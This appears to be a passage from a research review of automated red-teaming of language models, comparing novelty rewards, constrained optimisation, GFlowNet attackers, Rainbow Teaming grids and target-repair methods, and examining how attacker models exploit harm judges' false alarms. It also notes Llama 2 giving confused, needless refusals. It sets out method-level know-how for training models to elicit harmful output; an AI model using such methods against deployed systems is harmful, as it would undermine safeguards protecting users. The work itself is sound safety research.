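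These results reflect the effects of both the constraint and the change in neighbours. Two pairs of runs come closer to testing the constraint alone, because both attackers in each pair calculate novelty the same way.

| Novelty compared with | Rule for harm | ASR | Self-BLEU diversity | Vendi score, wording | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier attacks | Fixed weight | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
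| All earlier attacks | Constraint | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| 16 nearest attacks | Fixed weight | 0.481 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| 16 nearest attacks | Constraint | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Self-BLEU diversity is about the same in each pair, but both Vendi scores are clearly higher with the constraint. If the scores are shares of 1,000 attacks, which seems likely, the constraint raised the effective number of attacks with distinct meanings from 84 to 117 in one pair and from 102 to 128 in another. The constrained attackers also had to meet a minimum for readability, whereas Hong's method subtracts a penalty for gibberish. This difference probably matters little, because turning the minimum back into a reward changed each measure by less than its standard error.

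The attacker is always maximising some weighted sum, so it isn't obvious why the constraint should help. The benefit could come from the attacker learning to succeed before it pursues variety, from the waves, or from both.

### How much variety does success cost?

*DiveR-CT* concludes from its main table that success and variety clearly trade off, but the table shows a clear trade-off only for variety of wording. As the curiosity attacker's attack success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.87, its Self-BLEU diversity fell from 0.829 to 0.570. Its mean embedding distance and its Vendi score for meaning changed little, from 0.355 to 0.360 and from 0.083 to 0.076 respectively.

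One explanation is that the more successful attacker reuses phrases that work and applies them to new subjects. Tests by Song and colleagues showed that embeddings mostly reflect topic, so an attacker could use one strategy on many subjects and keep its embedding distance high. Stable variety of meaning therefore doesn't show that the attacker kept all its strategies.

Even for wording alone, diversity falls unevenly as ASR rises. The curiosity attacker's Self-BLEU diversity fell by only 0.027 between an ASR of 0.44 and 0.69, then by another 0.232 between 0.69 and 0.87. The constrained attacker shows a milder version of this pattern, with drops of 0.009 and then 0.088. An attacker that succeeds about half the time can apparently become much more successful before its wording becomes much more repetitive.

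Most of the repetition in plain reinforcement learning's attacks brought little or no extra success. Its ASR was less than two percentage points above those of the curiosity and constrained attackers at the top of the table, yet its Self-BLEU diversity was only 0.037, compared with 0.570 and 0.746 respectively. This fits the earlier evidence that training can narrow an attacker's output even when other attacks work just as well.

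Accepting a lower success rate does not guarantee variety either. The untrained attacker succeeded only 0.1% of the time, and its successes had a mean embedding distance of 0.018, lower than with plain reinforcement learning, though there were few to measure.

### Fixed weights on harder targets

The researchers also tested two larger models trained to avoid harmful responses, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 384,000 prompts per run. They kept the weight on harm at 1 for the curiosity attacker and the plain reinforcement learning attacker. For the constrained attacker, they set h to 0.6 so that it would succeed about as often as the plain one.

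The curiosity attacker's success rate dropped sharply against both targets and was the lowest of the three. Its attacks were generally less varied than the constrained attacker's. *DiveR-CT* presents these results only as a bar chart, without exact figures.

Suppose the library in the example improves its chatbot, so that A's harm score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and B's from 0.55 to 0.15, while their novelty stays the same. At a novelty weight of 1, the totals are now 0.50 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.95 for C. The question about opening hours now has the highest total, whereas the quiz had the highest on the old chatbot at the same weight.

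This is evidence against using the same weights for every target, although Hong and colleagues did so with reasonable success on their own targets. It is weaker evidence against weighted sums in general, because the researchers chose h for these targets but kept the curiosity attacker's default weights. A lower weight on novelty might have restored some of that attacker's success.

The other rules also have trouble with a target this hard. If no attack scores above 0.3, the attacker cannot reach a required average of 0.5, so the multiplier climbs to its limit and the attacker trains mostly on harm. With a gate at 0.5, no attack passes, and the attacker trains on harm alone. Testers would have to lower the required average or the gate for novelty to have much effect.

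### A gate with and without its threshold

Song and colleagues use a gate for each attack. A language model scores the target's last response for how closely it matches the intent (a), how far it complies (c) and how much detail it gives (d), all from 0 to 1. The harm score is

½ · a · ( c + d )

For example, a response that fully matches the intent and gets 0.8 for compliance and 0.4 for detail scores 0.6 overall. The attack earns novelty rewards only if this score is above a threshold and the attack is in the right format. Otherwise it can earn only the reward for effectiveness.

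The method standardises each novelty reward over only the attacks that pass, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It sets a minimum divisor so that tiny differences don't become large ones. It standardises the effectiveness reward over the whole group. This addresses a weakness in Hong's sum, where a reward can dominate just because its scores cover a wider range.

To test the gate, the researchers set the threshold to zero and used the same 30 intents as in their other ablations. Variety rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but ASR@1, the success rate of single attacks, fell from 66.7% (100 of 150) to 41.3% (62 of 150). The variety measure includes failed attacks, so some of the extra variety may come from attacks like C.

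Without the gate, the attacker made many more failed attempts, but the number of intents with at least one success fell only from 28 of 30 to 26. The loss would matter most to testers who can make only one or two attempts per intent.

In the ablations described earlier, removing either kind of novelty reward lowered both variety and success, which suggests that the two goals did not simply compete. But the number of intents with at least one success barely changed. It was 27 without the reward for rare strategies and 28 without the embedding rewards.

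When Song and colleagues scaled all the novelty weights together, they found that too much weight on novelty made the attacker succeed on fewer intents. At a scale of 0.25, it succeeded at least once on all 30 intents. At 0.7, the setting used in the main experiments, it succeeded on 28. At 1.5, it succeeded on only 22, an ASR@5 of 73.3%, although its attacks remained much more varied than without novelty rewards.

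The gate was in place throughout this test. It stops C from ranking above the others, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because B still ranks above A when the weight on novelty is 2. An attack that barely passes during training may also fail on another try, because the target's responses vary.

At the main setting, rewarding variety seems to reduce attack success only slightly. The harm reward comes from SEMA, the earlier attacker trained only for success, and both attackers learned from the same intents against the same target. On the 520 intents of AdvBench, Song's attacker succeeded on 82.7% of single attempts with a variety score of 0.363, compared with 77.2% and 0.174 for SEMA. HarmBench is a better test because AdvBench includes the training intents. On HarmBench, Song's attacker succeeded slightly less often than SEMA, at 68.6% compared with 70.6%, and its variety score was again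 much higher.

### Variety first, toxicity second

Lee and Lee handle variety and harmfulness in separate stages. In the first stage of their method, ToxiPrompt, a Llama model with one billion parameters learns to write varied prompts and gets no reward for harm. Novelty is a weighted average of how far a prompt differs from the rest of its batch in meaning and in wording. A second model then paraphrases the best candidates, and the method keeps the most novel versions.

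The second stage trains the attacker to get toxic responses from the target. The target answers each prompt several times, and the reward depends on the most toxic answer. This reward rises steeply around a toxicity threshold that increases during training, so moderately toxic answers receive a substantial reward early on and a smaller one later. A KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its first-stage behaviour and weakens over time. Novelty stays in the reward, so the second stage still uses a weighted sum, but it starts with an attacker that already writes varied prompts.

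To choose among versions of the attacker, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of average variety D and average toxicity T:

2DT / (D + T)

This score is low if either number is low, and it doesn't require choosing a weight. Using novelty for D and harm for T, A scores 0.33, B scores 0.57 and C scores 0.09, so B, the quiz, ranks first and C, the harmless question, ranks last. But the formula uses averages over a whole set, so it has the same loophole as the average constraint. A mix of 53% A and 47% C would score 0.51, even though neither attack scores above 0.33 by itself.

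In the main test, the attacker started from the same model it targeted, and the held-out data came from Anthropic's human red teaming. Lower Self-BLEU means more variety, so the harmonic mean uses 1 minus Self-BLEU as its variety term, D.

| Method | Self-BLEU | Distinct word pairs | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong's curiosity reward | 0.466 | 0.341 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| GBRT, which improves prompts using gradients | 0.403 | 0.650 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
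| CALM, a later development of the curiosity reward | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.946 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

ToxiPrompt did best on every measure, and also beat a fourth method that samples attacks in proportion to their reward. It beat CALM modestly in toxicity and by a very large margin in variety. Some of that variety may come from the human-written prompts that the attacker builds on. The methods also differ in many other ways, including the paraphrasing and the use of the most toxic of several answers, so this comparison can't show that separating the stages caused the improvement.

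The curiosity reward's toxicity of 0.158 is surprisingly low, given that the method often succeeded in other studies. As with the Llama targets above, part of the reason may be that the weights were chosen for another setting.

### Harm as a strict priority

Hong and colleagues propose addressing the weighting problem with constrained exploration, in particular the extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) algorithm. Chen and colleagues introduced EIPO in 2022 for games, where a curiosity bonus can distract an agent from scoring points. It maximises the task reward and the bonus together, but requires the task reward to be as high as the best policy could achieve. In red teaming, the task reward would be the harm score.

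Applied strictly to the three attacks, this rule would allow only A, because using B or C at all lowers average harm below 0.9. The rule becomes useful when several attacks tie for the top score, because EIPO would then use novelty to choose among them. Such ties often happen with a judge that gives only 1 or 0. With finer scores, the rule could exclude a very different attack for being slightly less harmful.

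The best achievable score is also unknown in advance. EIPO estimates it by training another policy on the task reward alone. In red teaming, that policy would be an attacker trained without a novelty reward, which mostly failed in two of Hong's four runs against GPT-3.5. A standard based on those two runs would be easy to meet, so novelty could again dominate the objective.

### When the goals conflict

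Whether more variety lowers an attacker's success rate depends partly on how many good attacks exist. Suppose ten attacks each succeed 90% of the time and another 40 each succeed 50% of the time. An attacker that repeats one of the ten can spread its output over all ten without lowering its success rate. If it spreads its output evenly over all 50, its success rate falls to 58%. The results for GPT2-alpaca show a similar pattern. Adding a novelty reward to plain reinforcement learning greatly increased variety with almost no drop in success rate, but variety of wording fell steeply as the attackers approached the highest success rates.

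Exploration can even raise success if the attacker hasn't yet found the ten best attacks and is stuck on one of the 40. This may be why Hong's attacker did better than plain reinforcement learning on GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, and why Song's did worse without its novelty rewards. On the Llama targets, where success was also hard to find, the curiosity reward apparently lowered success. Novelty seems to help when unfamiliar prompts have a fair chance of working. When almost all of them fail, an attacker with a fixed weight can get more reward by writing new, harmless prompts than by looking for the rare ones that succeed.

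How much a lower success rate matters also depends on how the testers will use the attacks. Of the 512,000 prompts in each main run of the constrained attacker, about 445,000 succeeded with h at 0.9 and about 248,000 with h at 0.5. Both sets contain far more prompts than people could read, so the smaller but more varied one is probably better for finding flaws. But if each query to the target is expensive, or people have to check every response, testers have more reason to accept some repetition in return for fewer failures.

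## Can an attacker be made varied without a novelty reward?

A novelty reward needs a measure of similarity, a record of earlier attacks and a rule for weighing novelty against harm. Researchers have tried several other ways to get varied attacks, each with its own requirements.

| Method | What testers must supply | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty reward | A similarity measure, and a weight, gate or constraint | Comparing each attack with earlier ones |
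| Sampling in proportion to reward | Temperatures, and thresholds for which attacks to keep | Storing attacks and training on them again |
| Filling a grid | Lists of risk categories and attack styles | Rewriting or sorting attacks to fit the cells |
| Withdrawing the reward for known attacks | A rule for when an attack counts as known | Checking each attack against the known ones |
| Training two attackers to differ | A weight on the difference | A second attacker |
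| Repairing the target during the search | The ability to retrain the target | Repeated safety tuning |

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an attacker to maximize its average reward. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If the quiz gets half as much reward as the false claim to have read the book, the attacker should still write the quiz, but half as often.

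Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way. They define the reward for a prompt x as

G(x) = exp( E[ log t ] / β ) · π₀(x)^( 1 / γ )

- t is the judge's probability that the target's response is toxic, and E averages over several responses to x.
- π₀(x) is the probability that the reference model would write x, which serves as a measure of how natural the prompt is.
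- β and γ are temperatures. Lowering β makes differences in toxicity count for more, and lowering γ does the same for naturalness.

The attacker should write a prompt x with probability G(x) / Z, where Z is the total of G over all possible prompts. Suppose the false claim always scores 0.9, the quiz 0.8 and a harmless question about opening hours 0.02, and the reference model is equally likely to write any of them. With β at 0.5, the ideal attacker writes the claim 56% of the time, the quiz 44% and the harmless question 0.03%. With β at 0.05, it writes the claim 91% of the time.

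Adding up G over every possible prompt is impossible, so training estimates Z along with the attacker's weights. It does this by reducing the loss

( log Z + log π(x) − log G(x) )²

which is zero when the attacker writes x exactly as often as it should. If the attacker writes the claim 90% of the time instead of 56%, reducing the loss makes the claim less common, even though it succeeds.

### The same ideal, reached differently

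When γ is 1, this ideal distribution has the same form as the best attacker under a KL penalty. *Active Attacks*, which builds on Lee's method, replaces the average logarithm with the judge's average probability, which makes the two distributions match exactly.

The updates can match too. The gradient of the loss is 2 · ( log Z + log π(x) − log G(x) ) times the gradient of log π(x). When all the training prompts come from the current attacker, the log Z term averages to zero, because the attacker's probabilities always add up to 1. The remaining terms average to the gradient of the KL-penalised objective multiplied by −2/β, so reducing the loss is the same as increasing that objective.

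PPO learns from the prompts the attacker currently writes, so a rare success stops influencing training once the attacker stops writing it. A GFlowNet can also learn from other prompts, because its loss should be zero for every prompt, whatever its origin. Lee and colleagues therefore draw about half of their training prompts from a store of earlier ones. They sample the rest from the attacker, often at a randomly chosen temperature between 0.5 and 2. An attack that the attacker now writes once in 200 tries can still be drawn from the store many times.

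Lee's logarithm may also help with targets that are hard to attack. Raising a prompt's score from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies G by as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the attacker can learn from small improvements in prompts that still fail. In Hong's objective, going from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009.

Sampling in proportion to G still favors some harmful prompts over others, however, because G also depends on naturalness. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that all score very high for toxicity. The logarithm of the naturalness factor is about −26 for one of them, and −83 and −88 for the other two, which are longer. On these figures, an ideal attacker would write the shortest prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. Lowering β to compensate risks rewarding odd text that the judge wrongly rates as harmful, while lowering γ leads to natural but harmless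 prompts.

Lee and colleagues solve this by adding a second stage of training. They save the GFlowNet attacker's prompts that pass thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then return to the original model and train it to imitate those prompts, weighting them equally. A similar step restored variety in d'Aliberti and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The second stage also makes the results less sensitive to the choice of β. When Lee and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet stage alone lost a lot of either variety or success, but adding the imitation stage preserved both.

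### GFlowNets against the curiosity reward

Lee and colleagues tested five targets. Against GPT-2 and Dolly, which have no strong safety training, the GFlowNet stage was enough to produce varied and effective prompts. Hong's curiosity attacker also found effective prompts against these two models, but they were less varied. The gap was much wider against safety-tuned targets. The success rates below are for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, and the training times are for Llama-2-7b-chat.

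| Attacker | Success on Gemma | Success of the same prompts on Llama-3-8b | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 5 days 7 hours |
| Curiosity reward | 0% | 0% | 4 days 7 hours |
| GFlowNet stage only | 12% | 6% | 1 day 18 hours |
| GFlowNet and imitation stages | 85% | 30% | 1 day 20 hours |

An attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on Gemma but on only one of ten other models. The imitation stage accounts for most of the GFlowNet attacker's success. An untrained model given five example attacks succeeded 18% of the time, and the GFlowNet attacker did worse than that without the imitation stage.

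On Llama-2-7b-chat, the full method succeeded 63% of the time, and its prompts had a mean embedding distance of 0.68. The curiosity attacker's prompts were more varied, at 0.85, but none succeeded. Lee and colleagues also tried to add an imitation stage to the curiosity attacker, but it had found no prompts suitable for imitation.

These zeros probably make the curiosity reward look weaker than it is. Hong and colleagues, using a different judge, found prompts that worked on a version of Llama 2, and in *Active Attacks* the same kind of attacker was moderately effective against four newer targets. Plain reinforcement learning found a working prompt for Gemma using the same harm score, so the novelty terms may have outweighed harm, as they seem to have done on the Llama targets in *DiveR-CT*. A smaller weight on novelty might have helped, although Lee and colleagues say they found it hard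 to balance novelty against harm.

GFlowNets are not immune to collapse either. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, call them notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, and argue that unreliable harm scores make the collapse worse. Their version avoids estimating Z by comparing prompts in pairs. For any prompts a and b, the ideal attacker satisfies

π(a) / π(b) = G(a) / G(b)

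and Z cancels out. They also add protection against noisy scores and against gibberish. As they are promoting a competing method, they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of ordinary GFlowNets.

### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Quality-diversity search collects good solutions of many different kinds instead of looking for a single best one. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, apply it to prompts. They set up a grid of ten risk categories, which are broad kinds of intent, by ten attack styles, which are kinds of strategy. Each of the 100 cells holds the most harmful prompt found for that combination so far. The search repeats these steps:

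1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, and then its attack style.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target responds to the new prompt, and a judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt obtained. The cell keeps the prompt with the more harmful response.

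In the library example, the search might take the false claim that gets an ending and rewrite it as a quiz that asks for a borrower's name. The judge compares responses in pairs because scores on a fixed scale can reach their maximum and then no longer show whether a new prompt is better.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Success was lower when the search wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works for one kind of harm therefore seems a useful starting point for another.

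But the grid alone does not guarantee variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, meaning the prompts became much more repetitive. The categories overlap, and one effective prompt could fill several cells with small changes. The filter is itself a simple novelty rule, since it rejects a new prompt that is too similar to the one it came from. Because it compares only those two prompts, it doesn't need a long history of earlier prompts or a weight for novelty.

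Rainbow Teaming doesn't train an attacker. Its mutator is a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters that follows written instructions. This saves the compute needed for training, but every round requires several calls to large models. Each run fills one grid with at most 100 prompts, so Samvelyan and colleagues had to fill 15 grids to get 1,500 prompts for safety tuning. A trained attacker can keep writing prompts for as long as testers want.

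### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use a grid to train attackers. Theirs has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. The attacker receives a cell to aim for, with category c and style s, and its reward is the average over the target's responses of

p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · R(y)

The first two factors are the probabilities, according to judge models, that the attack belongs to that category and that style. R(y) is the harm score.

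Suppose the library's attacker has to use a quiz to get a borrower's name. If it uses the false claim instead, with a harm score of 0.9, a category probability of 0.95 and a style probability of 0.05, its reward is only 0.04. A quiz with a harm score of 0.6 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 gets a reward of 0.51. Because the reward is the product of these three numbers, a harmless attack gets almost none however well it fits the cell, so there is no novelty weight to set.

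Wang and colleagues train four attackers with the GFlowNet loss and divide the styles among them. Every 400 steps, they reassign the styles, generally giving each attacker the ones it produces most. They also keep a separate store of prompts for each cell, so that common kinds of attack can't push out rare ones.

The table shows the share of cells filled and, in brackets, the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell. The highest possible sum is 154.

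| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% (64.2) | 58% (63.9) | 68% (81.2) |
| GFlowNet | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| Attacker told the cell, no reinforcement learning | 75% (64.0) | 83% (66.3) | 82% (101.1) |
| Full method | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

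A cell counts as filled even if its best prompt is harmless. Dividing each total harm score by the number of filled cells gives an average on Llama of 0.69 for the full method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet attacker. The full method therefore had a higher total because it filled more cells, not because its prompts were more harmful. Much of this increase in filled cells comes from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Even before any reinforcement learning, an attacker fine-tuned to follow such instructions filled at least as many cells as the GFlowNet attacker.

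As with Hong's novelty scores, the test measures what the method rewards. Wang and colleagues partly address this by having a different language model relabel the attack styles. With the new labels, the full method's totals fell to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, still well above the GFlowNet attacker's 71.7, 73.7 and 91.8. But the list of styles was the same, and they leave tests with other lists to future work. The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is also uneven, because Rainbow Teaming started from a weaker set of prompts than the trained attackers did. Wang and colleagues did not test the curiosity reward.

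Training took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for the GFlowNet attacker. Every method made the same number of queries, so the time saved comes from training four attackers in parallel.

A grid search can only fill cells that someone has defined. If the library's grid covers only endings and borrowers' names, a prompt that makes the chatbot invent books would be put in the wrong cell or lost. Song and colleagues' strategy labels and the goals that Beutel and colleagues generate in advance have the same limit, though a list of thousands of goals leaves fewer gaps than 14 categories. A novelty reward can favour a prompt that fits no category, but the judge must still recognise the result as harmful. A judge that checks only for endings and names would miss the invented books under either method.

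### Withdrawing the reward

*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (*Diversity Seeking Techniques* (2025)) proposes two ways of changing the attacker's rewards. One, called Defender, blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already discovered, so it has to find new ones to be rewarded.

Like a novelty reward, this makes the value of an attack depend on earlier attacks. But Defender only takes reward away, so a harmless question earns nothing extra for being new, and testers don't have to weigh novelty against harm. They still have to decide when a prompt counts as already discovered. If only exact copies count, the attacker can change one word and collect the reward again. A broader rule needs a measure of similarity, which is hard to choose.

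The other technique, Teamplay, trains two attackers together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward, which encourages them to search in different places. The two can differ without either being varied, since one could write only the false claim and the other only the quiz. The divergence could also be several times the highest possible harm score, so Teamplay needs a carefully chosen weight, much as a novelty reward does. The paper reports that both techniques made the prompts of existing reinforcement learning methods more effective and more varied.

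### Repairing the target during the search

An old attack also stops earning a reward if the target learns to refuse it. *Active Attacks* pauses the search at regular intervals and trains the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far. It then resets the attacker to its starting point, empties the store of prompts the attacker learns from, and begins another round. After the last round, it trains a final attacker to imitate successful prompts from all rounds.

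Here, whether an attack counts as new depends on how the target responds. If the library's chatbot learns to refuse every version of the false claim, no rewording will earn a reward, however different its embedding. If some version still works, the attacker can keep earning rewards from it, which is reasonable because the flaw is still there. The results depend heavily on how the target generalises. A chatbot that learns to refuse all questions about books would leave the attacker nothing more to find, even though many of the original model's flaws remained unknown.

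The paper tests this on four small targets. A classifier assigns each prompt to a harm category, and the variety score is the share of prompt pairs that fall into different categories. Prompts from the curiosity and GFlowNet attackers were fairly far apart in embedding space, but many fell into the same few categories. Adding the repairs to GFlowNet training spread the prompts over more categories while keeping them effective. Variety rose over the first five or so rounds, then levelled off.

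Tuning a target on prompts from the older, ordinary GFlowNet method did not fully protect it against prompts from *Active Attacks*, which still succeeded 31% of the time. GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target tuned on *Active Attacks* prompts.

With one target, the repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training. The need to retrain the target is a more serious limitation, because a developer can do this but an outside tester with only query access cannot. A novelty reward needs only the target's responses. Testers can also combine the two methods. *Active Attacks* reports that adding repairs made a curiosity attacker stronger too.

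Tava's experiments seem to contradict this. Updating the target delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it, and by the end the attacker had lost almost as much variety as one facing a frozen target. The result was partly expected, since *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* had set out to reproduce a loss of variety that an earlier study, AdvGRPO, reported when attacker and target trained together.

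Two differences between the methods could explain this. Tava's target learned from at most 64 attacks per update, whereas *Active Attacks* trains on all successful prompts collected so far. Tava also never reset the attacker, so any patterns it had learned carried over between updates.

Tava measured how much one attacker varied its approach to a given intent at one moment, whereas *Active Attacks* pools prompts from several attackers and looks at their harm categories. Each attacker could narrow to a few prompts, as Tava's did, and the pool would still be varied if repairs to the target pushed each one towards a different kind of harm. Restarting the attacker several times could produce some of that variety even without repairs. Running the same number of restarts against a frozen target would show how much the repairs add.

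## Does the search for novelty find real harm or mistakes by the judge?

A novelty reward encourages the attacker to find unfamiliar prompts whose responses the judge scores as harmful. But if the judge mistakenly gives a harmless response a high score, the attacker earns as much as it would for a real failure. Suppose the library's chatbot replies, "I can't tell you whether the gardener did it", and the judge scores this 0.97 as a leaked ending because the sentence names a character and a crime. An attacker rewarded only for success would probably repeat the question, while one that also earns a novelty reward has a reason to look for new questions that cause other scoring mistakes.

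Even rare mistakes by the judge add up over a long run. In the main experiments of *DiveR-CT*, each attacker sent 512,000 prompts to the target. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, a target that never responds harmfully will still appear to do so about 512 times (512,000 × 0.001). Training can increase this number, because it makes the attacker more likely to generate prompts whose responses were flagged, whether or not the judge was right.

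False alarms matter most when the target is hard to attack. Suppose a judge catches every real failure and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If the target fails on 40% of 1,000 prompts, the judge flags 400 real failures and 6 harmless responses. If the target fails on only 0.1% of them, the judge flags 1 real failure and about 10 harmless responses.

### How often judges are wrong

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges with human labels on 1,040 responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to an automated attack called GCG. The human labels counted 48 responses as successes and 992 as failures. The paper gives error counts for four of the judges:

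| Judge | Real successes found (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged responses that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 0.6% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 2.0% | 69% |
| Matching of words and phrases | 41 | 27 | 2.7% | 60% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 4.5% | 22% |

Even the lowest of these rates would produce about 3,100 false alarms in 512,000 harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier, which Tava used as a judge, missed successful attacks far more often than it counted failed ones as successes. OpenAI Moderation often made both kinds of error. This is a reason for caution about the harmful-content experiment of Beutel and colleagues, which used a moderation classifier from OpenAI to judge success. These rates come from one kind of attack and may not apply to others.

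The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the responses and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes.

Two smaller checks found few errors, but all of them overstated the attacker's success. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 disagreed with two human raters on 5 of 97 responses, each time counting a safe response as compliance. In *SynChain* (2026), people audited 100 runs of AI agents that operate computers and disagreed with the judge on four, all false alarms. Four errors in the same direction could easily be chance (p = 0.125 in the paper's own test).

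Judges may be least reliable on the unusual prompts that a novelty reward favours. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels when the type of attack, the target or the kind of harm changed. It warns that adversarial prompts may produce distorted responses unlike those used to validate the judge. The judges were consistently poor at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones, and the effect of changing the attack depended on the target.

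*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues that optimising an attacker against a judge inevitably also optimises for the judge's false alarms. But part of the improvement in its experiment remained after a correction based on human labels.

Human labels are also imperfect. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that people on a panel often disagree about what counts as a successful attack, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2022.

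### The 196 prompts that worked on Llama 2

In their best-known result, Hong and colleagues used a tiny attacker model to find 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid them. The developers of Llama 2 had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. Both groups measured toxicity with the same classifier, which was trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech.

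Their main table gives four examples:

| Subject of the prompt | Content of the reply | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Being a doctor | The user can't become a doctor, because the user is a language model | 94% |
| The achievements of a Chinese cook | A cook has no personal life and so can't have done anything important in it | 88% |
| What a child can do for a parent | Children can't do anything for a parent | 85% |
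| Playing college football | College football is not a real or safe activity | 51% |

All four replies are polite, confused and wrong. The one about the cook could offend someone, since it denies a person a life outside work, but none of the four contains abuse, a threat or dangerous advice.

An appendix adds 11 examples, one of which repeats the reply about children. The other ten scored from 67% to 99%. The highest-scoring reply says cats can't be friends with humans because they are not sentient. Another says dogs and cats can't live in the same house. One prompt rambles about dating a group of children, and the reply rightly objects that children can't consent, but it still scored 97%.

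The target's instructions help explain these replies. Llama 2 was told that if a question made no sense or was not factually coherent, it should explain why instead of answering. Ten of the 14 distinct replies say that the question makes no sense or is incoherent, often in nearly the same words. The attacker seems to have learned to ask slightly odd questions that trigger this instruction and lead the target to deny that people or animals can do ordinary things. A classifier trained to detect implicit hate speech might mistake such denials for demeaning remarks about a group, though nobody tested this explanation.

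These examples show a real fault, because a chatbot shouldn't tell people that children can do nothing for their parents. But the fault is confusion and needless refusal, which testers would record separately from toxicity.

The other 182 responses could include some that are truly toxic. If so, it is odd that the researchers chose none of them for the published examples. The paper also doesn't give the number of prompts sent to Llama 2. If it was 40,000, as in the other instruction-following tests, the 196 successes are 0.49% of the total, which is below every judge's false-alarm rate in the table above. The paper doesn't report how many such prompts plain reinforcement learning found either, so we can't tell from this result whether novelty made the difference.

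Hong and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. They acknowledge finding fewer toxic responses than they did with Dolly, which had no comparable safety training, but argue that finding any shows that curiosity helps uncover responses that fixed test sets miss. They also conclude that the usual training on human preferences is not enough to make models safe, a stronger claim that the published examples don't support.

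For comparison, the researchers asked 16 people from among themselves and their colleagues to spend five minutes each trying to get toxic responses from Llama 2. None of the 100 attempts scored above 50%, which the researchers took as evidence that automated red teaming is effective. But at a success rate of 0.49%, there is about a 61% chance that all 100 attempts would fail. The participants were also trying to provoke toxicity, so they were unlikely to try innocuous questions, such as whether a cat is a good friend.

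The results on Dolly are more convincing because the published responses include openly racist and sexually explicit text, which most people would call toxic. So the same method can find real harm in a weak target but mostly false alarms in a stronger one.

### Checking with a second classifier

One way to detect exploitation of the judge is to score the same responses with a classifier that wasn't used in training. If an attacker has learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes, its success rate should fall under the second.

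Hong and colleagues compared their training classifier's scores for Dolly's responses with those from two other toxicity classifiers and found correlations of 0.95 and 0.92. They concluded that the attacker had not overfitted to one judge. The high correlations are reassuring, but classifiers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 responses from each method and described the agreement as close to perfect, but the published figures are less clear. The reported precision is 0.71. Precision normally means the share of flagged responses that are really toxic, but the table of agreements and disagreements shows a share of 53% as labelled, or 87% if its axes were swapped. The 0.71 figure matches the table only if "not toxic" is the category being detected. GPT-4 may therefore have rejected between about one in eight and nearly half of the judge's toxic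 verdicts, even though its instructions defined toxicity very broadly.

*DiveR-CT* compares attackers by rescoring every prompt from training with a second hate speech classifier. Plain reinforcement learning lost most of its apparent success under the new classifier. Among the other attackers, those trained to reach high success rates also lost a good deal, those with moderate targets lost less, and those with the lowest targets had more success than before. When the constrained attacker and the curiosity attacker had similar success rates under the training classifier, the constrained attacker always did better under the second one.

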